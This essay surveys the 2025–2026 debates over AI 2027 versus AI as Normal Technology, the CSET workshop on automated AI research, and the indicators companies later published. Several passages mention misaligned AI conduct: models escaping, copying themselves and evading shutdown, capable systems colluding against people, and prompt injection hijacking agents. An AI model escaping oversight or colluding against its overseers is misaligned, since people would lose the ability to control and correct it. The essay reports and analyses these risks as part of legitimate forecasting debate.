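Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed the argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy working on how the world can prepare for extremely advanced AI, summarised Narayanan's position with the example of an agent that books travel. The agent has to try real bookings, get some wrong and learn from the failures. This is slow because the data takes time to collect and customers may not want to test an agent that still has bugs. Self-driving cars have the same problem. In the meantime, developers build narrow products and write a lot of code to deal with unusual cases.

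Narayanan accepted the summary with one correction. He thought AI systems could learn to handle unusual cases without special code, but would often have to learn this by doing tasks inside real organisations.

Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulated workplaces, which produce data easily. Practice on them might make AI systems much better at learning in general. She imagined that 10 million attempts at video games could cut the number of real-world examples an AI system needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that such a result would be strong evidence against his thesis, as would a truly convincing simulation of the real task.

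He also thought the consequences of mistakes mattered, separately from the difficulty of getting data. He had found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops on the web, because a bad report wastes some of the reader's time while a bad purchase costs money.

Cotra suspected that AI systems were unreliable because they lacked certain abilities. They were already superhuman at some parts of coding but worse than people at noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples. If they caught up at those two skills, developers might not have to remove errors one at a time with huge amounts of data. Narayanan granted that the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably could logically close quickly, but he thought a long delay was most likely. The speed limit is therefore a forecast about how AI systems will learn, which is a much weaker claim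 than its name implies.

Narayanan's favourite test was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the chatbot moved first, so he could see its move and win every time. When he asked one model why he was so good, it attributed his success to reading robot minds. It did not account for the fact that players in a chat take turns, while in the real game they move at the same time. He doubted that better reasoning could make up for such gaps in context, but said an experiment could change his mind.

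### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill that developers had built entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning. The agent could be too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

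Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that 2025 or 2026 brought a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be a big shift and would significantly change his assessment. He recalled that people had expected such agents within a week of GPT-4's release, but had then run into half a dozen separate barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent.

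By December 2026 AI agents were far closer to this than when the two spoke, but probably not there. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate it would complete an errand made up of three equally hard tasks about 38 per cent of the time (0.726³), assuming failures were independent. Booking a flight may well be easier than the average OSWorld task, and newer models may do better, though no model in Epoch AI's November trial met Epoch's standard for employees. Working slowly has also not made agents reliable in the way Cotra imagined, since GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task to achieve its score.

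The test is not fully specified, because it depends on what Narayanan would want to use. Someone who checks every email before it is sent can tolerate a less reliable assistant than someone who gives it a credit card.

Cotra has better evidence on learning. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which required it to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. That is close to one of the two skills she thought AI lacked. Narayanan had asked whether such learning would carry over from games to open-ended tasks, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

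Cotra asked most of the questions and said less about what would change her mind. She would feel safer if AI turned out to need billions of examples specific to each job, because it would then do harm on a small scale first and people would have many chances to respond. She worried that companies would instead put nearly all their effort into using AI for research and earn just enough from products to keep going. Narayanan thought this unlikely because so much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He agreed that some executives had openly stated that strategy, but thought the market had forced them to work much harder on products than they had hoped.

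They also discussed dangerous abilities. Narayanan thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defences on that basis. The best crux from FRI's 2023 study, whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, would therefore have been of little use with him. He would rather weak models spread first, so that defences can improve gradually. Cotra doubted that defenders could rely on AI systems to keep each other in check, since powerful systems with bad goals might cooperate against people.

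She then asked him about a hypothetical trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred to tighten controls on the materials and hoped earlier tests would give some warning. But he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

### Three recorded debates

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* were also defended in one-on-one debates. On 6 May 2025 Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* met Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* at an online event, which MacKenzie announced for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary by the AI policy commentator dkalish, both agreed that artificial general intelligence would not arrive overnight. Lifland conceded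 that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought it much less likely than continued rapid progress towards an AI remote worker far faster than any human.

Kapoor and Lifland agreed that governments should make companies more open about what their models can do, and should prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses. They still disagreed about the future of work. Kapoor expected people and institutions to keep some work for themselves, with many jobs changing into monitoring and checking AI systems. Lifland thought this would be a brief transition, because AI would soon be better than people at monitoring too, and he expected it to take over whatever work remained.

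Kapoor also debated Daniel Kokotajlo in 2025, and they met again in June 2026 on a live episode of the podcast Hard Fork. Kapoor still argued that AI would spread through society like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo still argued that an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the essay's technical predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor also praise them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but write that his predictions about effects on society mostly did not even get the direction right. Kokotajlo conceded this point, his best-known concession, in a podcast with one of the two, who do not say which of them it was.

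Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. It is only one forecaster's record, and it supports both sides. He foresaw the technology so well that his prediction of automated AI research should be taken seriously. But much of what follows in *AI 2027* depends on how politicians, companies and the public react, which is the kind of prediction he got wrong.

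### Kokotajlo against Narayanan

In November 2024, Kokotajlo and Narayanan appeared together on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, which looks for common ground between people who disagree. Their longer debate came out in June 2025 on the Limitless Podcast, whose hosts asked whether AI was normal technology.

Kokotajlo began by asking Narayanan for a rival scenario and when it would start to differ from *AI 2027*. Narayanan answered that 2027 would look more or less like 2025 and that large changes would take decades. He suggested, for example, that software companies might stop selling one program to hundreds of customers. AI could write a new one for each client, and engineers would spend their time finding out what clients wanted. Kokotajlo replied that he too expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, AI improves rapidly inside AI companies that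 year, and the economy changes only in 2028. He expected the move from superintelligence to a fully automated economy to take about a year, while Narayanan's view implied closer to twenty.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo also discussed what "superintelligence" meant. Narayanan argued that most tasks resemble writing more than chess. In his view, a faster machine wins easily at chess because computation is the limit there, while writing is limited by knowledge of the world, disagreement over what good writing is, and how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo said his definition allowed for this, since a system only slightly better than the best human at every relevant task would count. Narayanan then asked why such a small advantage should speed up the economy so dramatically.

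Kokotajlo's team calculated how much AI could speed up AI research, partly by asking researchers at AI companies how much slower they would work with less computing power. AI researchers that think thirty times as fast as people but use the same chips have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. If that shortage made research three times slower, for example, the net gain would be tenfold. The team combined several such methods and lowered the result to be cautious, which gave a 25-fold speed-up for AI slightly better than the best human researchers.

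He had no comparable calculation for the rest of the economy and reasoned instead from the gap between the best people and ordinary professionals, which is very large in some fields. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), another release of the debate, he estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. He thought superintelligent managers might outpace SpaceX by a similar factor, so they could transform the economy in a third or a fifth of the time America took to convert its factories in the Second World War.

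Narayanan answered that one surgeon may be much faster than another, but the hospital as a whole hardly speeds up, because surgery is a small part of what it does. The internet removed the trip to the library but did not make knowledge work ten times faster, as people had predicted it would. When one bottleneck is removed, the next slowest step becomes the new bottleneck. Kokotajlo replied that SpaceX and Boeing face many of the same bottlenecks, and that a good organisation finds ways around them.

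The SpaceX comparison shows that bottlenecks slow some organisations much more than others. But it relies on one exceptional company in one industry, and it is weak evidence about courts or hospitals, which cannot simply redesign the product. Kokotajlo's one-year estimate is also partly a political forecast, because he assumed that governments would give superintelligent AI money, political support and legal authority over factories.

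Most of the remaining discussion was about that forecast. Narayanan distinguishes capability, what an AI system can do, from power, what people permit it to do. Kokotajlo agreed that the two could be separated in principle, but he expected AI companies to tell the government that China would deploy its systems everywhere, and he expected the government to give in. When he compared AI to an alien species whose population doubles every six months, Narayanan answered that people could choose not to let AI systems multiply and control resources unsupervised. Polls showed that Americans were more apprehensive than excited about AI, and Narayanan thought this could support a strong public backlash.

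Narayanan also thought that ordinary liability would make companies careful. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, Canadian courts made the airline pay for the loss. He argued that if even a simple chatbot can lead to a lawsuit, companies will have to find better ways of controlling AI before they trust it with anything important. Kokotajlo agreed that companies were right to be cautious at the time, but he did not expect their caution to survive a race with China. He joked that in 2028 Narayanan would be writing op-eds against handing power to superintelligences while the president shouted him down.

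Kokotajlo and Narayanan both conceded more than they had to. Narayanan had accused *AI 2027* of encouraging the arms race it warns about. Kokotajlo called this his number one concern about the scenario, and said that if he regretted the scenario on his deathbed, this would probably be why. He had gambled that the companies were heading for an arms race anyway and that public attention would do more good than harm. Narayanan admitted that if superintelligence did arrive by 2027 and research on controlling AI had not sped up to match, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another fifteen years to prepare.

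Kokotajlo did not pursue Narayanan's most important concession. While arguing that armies of superintelligences would bring only slight gains in law or medicine, Narayanan made an exception for AI research, which he called a purely computational problem. An explosion proponent needs that exception more than any other. It means that his argument from writing and surgery doesn't apply to AI research, the step where *AI 2027* departs from ordinary technological change. Narayanan can still consistently doubt an intelligence explosion, because he also thinks that AI researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas and that learning requires deployment.

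At the end of the debate, Kokotajlo said he expected the world to be radically different by 2030, though his estimate had slipped by about a year, towards 2028. If he was wrong, he imagined AI would have many useful applications but AI-automated AI research would never really take off. Narayanan expected that by then AI would transform some jobs completely and most of them task by task, without replacing workers on a large scale. He thought education, art and people's relationships with AI companions would change sooner than the economy. Each also said when he would give up. Narayanan would do so first, as soon as national policy revolved around a race to build AGI, while Kokotajlo would retire once companies had superintelligence and the government's backing.

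### The written replies

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objects to six claims he found in their essay.

| Claim | Alexander's objection |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The most aggressive adopters set the pace, and careful institutions matter less |
| The outside world puts strict speed limits on AI | The limits depend on how much data AI needs, and that can fall |
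| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Mozart and Einstein are hard to rank, but Mozart is clearly smarter than a tree shrew |
| People can control AI without alignment | This works near human level but not against a far more capable opponent |
| Policymakers can give speculative risks low priority | In early 2020 a COVID-19 pandemic also rested on unproven assumptions |
| Distant dangers need no preparation yet | Climate change and antibiotic resistance would be easier to deal with if people had started earlier |

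The tone is friendlier than the list suggests. Alexander considers Narayanan and Kapoor roughly three-quarters allies, because they also want transparency, whistleblower protection, AI incident reporting and international cooperation.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, though not point by point. They used the passage on forecasting to show how badly the exchange had gone. Their earlier essay had predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made humans perfect forecasters. They replied that they had never thought of human ability as biological. In their view, people forecast well because they have polls, training and tools, including AI, and will improve as those improve.

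Both sides therefore believed that human forecasting could get better. They disagreed about whether an AI system with a great deal of computing power would have a decisive advantage over people with simple tools, and the argument about evolution did not help settle that.

This experience partly explains why Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground is hard to find. In their view, the two documents describe different chains of cause and effect. A sufficiently capable AI system removes the obstacles to its own use in one, while in the other the obstacles lie outside the system and remain however capable it becomes. A story that combines steps from both may not be coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this makes them more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

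They are right that the two stories conflict, but a person can consistently think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will automate AI research as in *AI 2027* and a 70 per cent chance that it won't, and prepare for both. Lifland did something similar when he called Kapoor's prediction plausible but less likely, as did Kokotajlo when he described the 2030 he would expect if he was wrong.

### Hospitals and doctors

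The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports its claim that AI spreads slowly with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit another crime. Most still run on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety concerns, and give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

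Alexander, a doctor himself, thought the skeptics were looking at the wrong kind of AI. A hospital that buys a prediction tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. He cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said he and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed. Hardly any of this use went through the institutions whose caution the skeptics expected to slow AI down.

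Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures do not show what people use AI for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even asking for a second opinion sensible, because an unreliable assistant can still catch errors, and they think malpractice law and professional codes will stop doctors from handing over their decisions.

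The difference between 76 and 12 per cent is so large that the two surveys almost certainly measured different habits. Part of the dispute is over what counts as adoption. Alexander counts a doctor consulting a chatbot, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how often, for how long and for what. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

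Narayanan and Kapoor now say they were wrong on one point, when they dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. People started using the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, but a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion feel dramatically faster and may make it slightly faster.

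However, Alexander's case in *AI 2027* depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, not by doctors. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own systems and already do, so the reasons for delay in hospitals apply only weakly to them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, which limits it as a response to a forecast about arms races. Their evidence about hospitals is a good reason to expect that patients will see change slowly, but it has little bearing on whether an AI company can automate its own research.

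Cotra made the same point more abstractly. In her view, Narayanan was describing how long AI would take to reach every job, including those in medicine and law, where the most cautious adopters set the pace. She was asking where AI would first have explosive consequences, perhaps through an illegitimate use that no regulator had approved.

### Learning to drive

According to the essay, self-driving cars have taken so long because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Alexander replied that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He argues that today's AI systems need decades of driving only because they learn so much less from each hour than people do. He calls the amount learned from a given amount of experience data efficiency, and sees no reason why it should stay at its present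 level or stop at the human level.

A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles disputed the example in a comment on the AI Futures Project article. To turn right at speed, a rider must briefly push the handlebars to the left. Instructors don't teach this; they tell students to look where they want to go, and the students' bodies do almost everything correctly without their noticing. The reader suggested that evolution had already built most of the necessary skill and that lessons merely connect it to a new machine. If so, the teenager's twenty hours build on hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox supports this objection.

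That weakens the example of the teenager more than the argument. AI developers do not have to repeat evolution if training in games and simulations can do the same job, as Cotra proposed, but the example does not show that it will.

Data efficiency also removes only one kind of delay, the wait for enough cases to accumulate. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 legal cases a day. An AI system that needs ten million cases has to wait 1,000 days for them, while one that needs 10,000 waits one day. But a system learning which medical treatment keeps patients alive for five years has to wait five years for the results, even if it can learn everything from one small trial. Narayanan and Kapoor mean both kinds of delay when they refer to experiments on people and organisations. Alexander answers the first kind well. He suggests that a sufficiently efficient AI could learn a great deal about society from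 ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of conversations a day. That would make some new experiments unnecessary, but not the ones whose results nobody has yet seen.

Which kind of delay matters more depends on the task. Apart from large training runs, much AI research gives quick results, so data efficiency would help it more than it would help medicine.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation of AI research would probably increase gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment" at which recursive self-improvement begins. Alexander agreed, because his team's model contains no discontinuities either, but he remarked that Mount Everest is continuous too and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. In his debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo had already described the stages of *AI 2027* as convenient labels on continuous progress. When the two teams later wrote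 *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team again described progress as continuous but expected it to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research.

The two sides did not dispute whether progress would be continuous, or whether 2027 would look like 2025. A curve that doubles every month is as smooth as one that doubles every year, but after a year it has grown 4,096-fold.

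The difference matters because Narayanan relies on continuity to provide warning. He told Cotra that early, mild versions of a danger would appear first, provided that people did enough of the right kinds of measurement. Continuity guarantees that the warning comes before the harm, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to act on it. Suppose evaluators notice a dangerous ability at a tenth of the level at which it does serious harm, so that it has to double a little more than three times to reach that level. At one doubling a year, governments have about three years and four months to act. At one doubling a month, they have just over three months, less time than most laws take to pass.

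The disagreement is therefore about the speed of progress, and about whether fast progress inside AI companies can stay hidden. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan predicted that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual no matter what happened inside the companies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that recursive self-improvement is a long way off and involves more unsolved research problems than its authors had realised. Intelligence explosion proponents think that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome the regulations and delays outside.

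Cotra suggested that outsiders could find out early if they could see whether staff at AI companies were letting AI systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would change his mind about much of what they had discussed. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the companies' coding, which is part of what Cotra described, but also the part outsiders can most easily measure. Both wanted rules that would force companies to reveal the rest.

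## The July 2025 workshop on automating AI research

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on what outsiders would need to see inside AI companies, a problem Cotra and Narayanan had discussed three months earlier. For a day and a half, people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI could automate AI research and how anyone could tell. The results appeared the following January in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

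The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Fourteen people wrote the report, including Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini took part in the workshop but did not help write the report. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, said in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Greenblatt, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen argued so fiercely in the first session that they carried on through the coffee break.

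Participants did not dispute that companies already used AI in their research. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

### Four pictures of automated research

Toner and colleagues found that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. They describe four.

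| Picture | Where it leads | What an observer sees in the early years | What would eventually set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does all the research, and the speed-up grows from 20 per cent to a thousandfold | AI does more of the work each year, and research goes a little faster | Hard tasks give way as easily as simple ones did |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but its abilities level off early | The same | Automation keeps rising while progress slows |
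| Amdahl-type bottleneck | Some tasks resist automation, and people stay closely involved | Coding and experiments go faster | The same few tasks hold everything up for years |
| Expanding pie | Research may go very fast, but people remain central | Researchers hand over some tasks and take up others | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do |

The early years look alike with or without an intelligence explosion because AI takes over the easiest tasks first, and the difficult ones have not yet slowed research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly but can never do the last 30 per cent, research follows the same path as in an explosion until it is about 3.3 times as fast, and then stays at that speed. Seeing research go twice as fast would therefore not be enough to tell the two scenarios apart.

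An explosion and a fizzle are the same feedback loop with different returns to research. In two hypothetical worlds, AI already supplies nearly all the research effort, and software efficiency takes a year to double for the first time. The returns parameter *r* is 1.2 in one world and 0.8 in the other. The second doubling takes just under 11 months where *r* is 1.2 and just over 14 where it is 0.8, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. The fourth takes about eight and a half months and 20 months, respectively. Because AI does nearly all the work in both worlds, figures on automation would not help tell them apart at any stage, and an observer would have to measure progress itself.

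To explain the expanding pie, Toner compares researchers who let AI write their code with programmers who gave up punch cards and then assembly language. Each change left people with higher-level work. But researchers would also move to higher-level work before an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, they spend early 2027 managing teams of AI agents, shortly before the agents can work without them.

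Automation statistics can also overstate AI's share of the work if they leave out new tasks. Suppose AI takes over all 100 tasks on a list while researchers discover 50 new ones that only people can do. AI then does 100 per cent of the tasks on the old list but 67 per cent of those on an updated list. Anyone who tracks automation therefore has to keep updating the list.

### Can evidence settle the dispute?

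Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress and a plateau below human ability in at least some important areas. The report's central finding is that it will be hard to settle their disagreement with evidence in advance, because each side has a reason to think contrary results are temporary.

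Its first example is that AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could answer that the models merely lacked good software tools and would catch up once they had them. In the second example, AI can do a growing share of research tasks. This looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, unless the tasks it has taken over are unusually easy to describe and check, in which case rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

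Both views can be tested, but only slowly. If AI systems did all of a company's research for several years and progress never sped up, it would be hard to keep expecting automation to cause an intelligence explosion. If they became far better than people at everything within months, that would rule out a plateau below human ability. But either result would come too late to help a government decide whether to prepare.

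The two views can be tested sooner if people commit to dates. A skeptic who says that AI will still fail at ordinary computer tasks in two years can be proved wrong, but one who moves on to another bottleneck each time AI overcomes the last cannot. Nor can a proponent who calls every obstacle temporary without saying how long it can last. Toner and colleagues attach no dates to either side's explanations, which makes the two views look more resistant to evidence than they need to be.

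Computer use has improved a great deal since 2025, though it remains unreliable, so the mouse-and-keyboard example now mostly supports the proponents. Some broader claims about software also now look wrong. Around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Ege Erdil said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its Claude models succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the results, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Erdil's larger claim, that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder, could still be right.

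The second example is less settled. Anthropic also asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. In April 2026 its best model beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. This is some evidence that AI is improving at judgement as well as at easily specified tasks. But on 127 other occasions, when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

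Greenblatt changed his forecast because several models released around the start of 2026 exceeded his expectations, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, puts his new estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 30 per cent, up from 15. He also thinks that not much of current AI research consists straightforwardly of tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, which is the skeptics' point. His revision shows that evidence can change people's views, although here it changed the expected timing and did not turn a skeptic into a proponent.

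Toner offers another explanation for the stalemate. She describes AI progress as an S-shaped curve and asks how long the lead-up is, how steep the middle is and how high the ceiling is. People tend to answer either short, steep and high or long, gradual and low. But one can't infer much about the ceiling from a short lead-up. Toner's own default expectation is close to a plateau above human ability, which fits neither set of answers.

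### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Even fully automating AI research might change little outside AI companies at first. Some participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. As Toner describes their intuition, such a system could train a model for any job, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others expected it to struggle with designing biological molecules or with geopolitical strategy, which requires seeing how other governments react.

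Much of this depends on sample efficiency, which Alexander called data efficiency in his dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor that same summer. The workshop added a separate question about serial experimentation, where researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose developing a drug takes ten rounds of tests, each lasting six months. A million AI scientists would still need five years unless they could guess well enough to skip some rounds, or could use simulation or automated laboratories to make the rounds shorter.

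Simulation already works for many robotics tasks, but medicine is harder to simulate. Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment, said in the same podcast episode that a drug can be toxic within seconds or only after years, and that researchers have to observe the toxicity in a living body.

In reply to Narayanan's argument about real-world data, Tom Davidson told Transformer that AI companies are in a better position to automate their own research because they produce the data themselves. Toner and colleagues agree that the companies have this advantage, but think they may lack the data they need outside AI research. They cite OpenAI engineers who worked directly with farmers in Iowa to adapt AI to farming. A company could therefore automate all its research and still need years to affect other industries, which might give governments time to respond.

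This disagreement should be easier to test than the one about an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already check whether new AI systems need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether skills learned in simulation work in the real world. A negative result would make a sudden transformation of the world outside AI companies less likely, though it would not rule out fast progress inside them.

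### What to measure

Participants proposed and ranked possible indicators, and the report marks those that seemed especially feasible to collect or especially valuable.

| Indicator | Feasible now | Most valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | Yes | Yes |
| Pace of progress in AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Impressions of researchers at AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Success at "messy" tasks, with vague goals and much context | | Yes |
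| Learning new facts and skills on the fly | | Yes |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks companies give to AI | | Yes |
| Tests of engineering and of running experiments | Yes | |
| Gap between a company's internal and public models | Yes | |
| Tests of generating ideas and of research strategy | | |
| Research spending, hiring and changes in what researchers do | | |

The tests have four levels. AI systems first have to handle engineering, such as debugging and managing computing clusters, then carry out experiments, then propose experiments, and finally choose a research direction and set priorities. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the two highest levels. They worry that evidence about these might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels. This helps only if the levels are roughly evenly spaced,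 which people who expect a plateau doubt.

Changes in what researchers do would be the most direct evidence for an expanding pie, but that indicator received neither mark. Except for the pace of progress and messy tasks, the marked indicators are better at showing how far automation has gone than which of the four pictures is correct. The pace of progress would eventually distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. The gap between clean and messy work was still one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting a year after the workshop, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

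Researchers' impressions have proved less useful than their two marks imply. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found it gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

### What companies have published since

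OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish some of these indicators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

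In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1 per cent in February, and no part of the work was fully autonomous in August, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July records, and Claude models researched and rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. If Anthropic keeps using that list, the index could approach 100 per cent even if the company's research grows to include new kinds of work.

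METR staff also worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, with access that outsiders rarely get. Their estimate that the pace had roughly doubled does not distinguish an explosion from a bottleneck, because the two look the same at that point. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR could not say whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or whether other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

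METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the workshop's finding about evidence. It explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for the people who saw it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the redactions and to Anthropic's plan to go public in November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Toner and colleagues had already warned that companies might share information selectively to attract investors.

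Governments have required companies to disclose very little of this. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Saif Khan (who had helped to organise the workshop) and colleagues find that American law leaves nearly all of CSET's indicators to voluntary disclosure. The US government used emergency powers to collect some information privately in 2024, but never finalised a rule to make the reporting permanent. Bills before Congress in August 2026 would require companies to report on risks and incidents involving models they use only internally. Fist and colleagues support such reporting but would keep disclosure of research indicators voluntary, whereas OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

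### Agreement on preparing now

Participants disagreed about the odds of an intelligence explosion but broadly agreed that one is possible and warrants preparation now. The agreement on preparation is more substantial, since people who put the odds at 1 per cent and at 90 can both call an explosion possible. If research could accelerate in secret, with few visible effects until powerful systems began to operate outside the company that built them, governments could not safely wait for proof.

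Participants did not settle on strong policy recommendations. They generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory and what companies should tell the public as well as the government. Some with government experience valued what companies already shared informally with agencies. The report warns that strict disclosure laws could give lawyers more say over what companies share and unintentionally restrict these informal exchanges. It also suggests better defences against cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI's abilities and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI progress were slow.

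Fist and colleagues go further and propose thresholds beyond which policy would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest automated research. They think this could appeal to both camps, because much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different predictions. A skeptic who doesn't expect AI ever to reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to it. The two sides would still need to agree on when AI had reached it, and Anthropic's experience suggests this may be difficult. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

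## The joint essay by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Nicholas Carlini, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen spent the two days of the CSET workshop looking for something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found nothing. Their near-term predictions mostly overlapped, though they still had very different expectations of the distant future.

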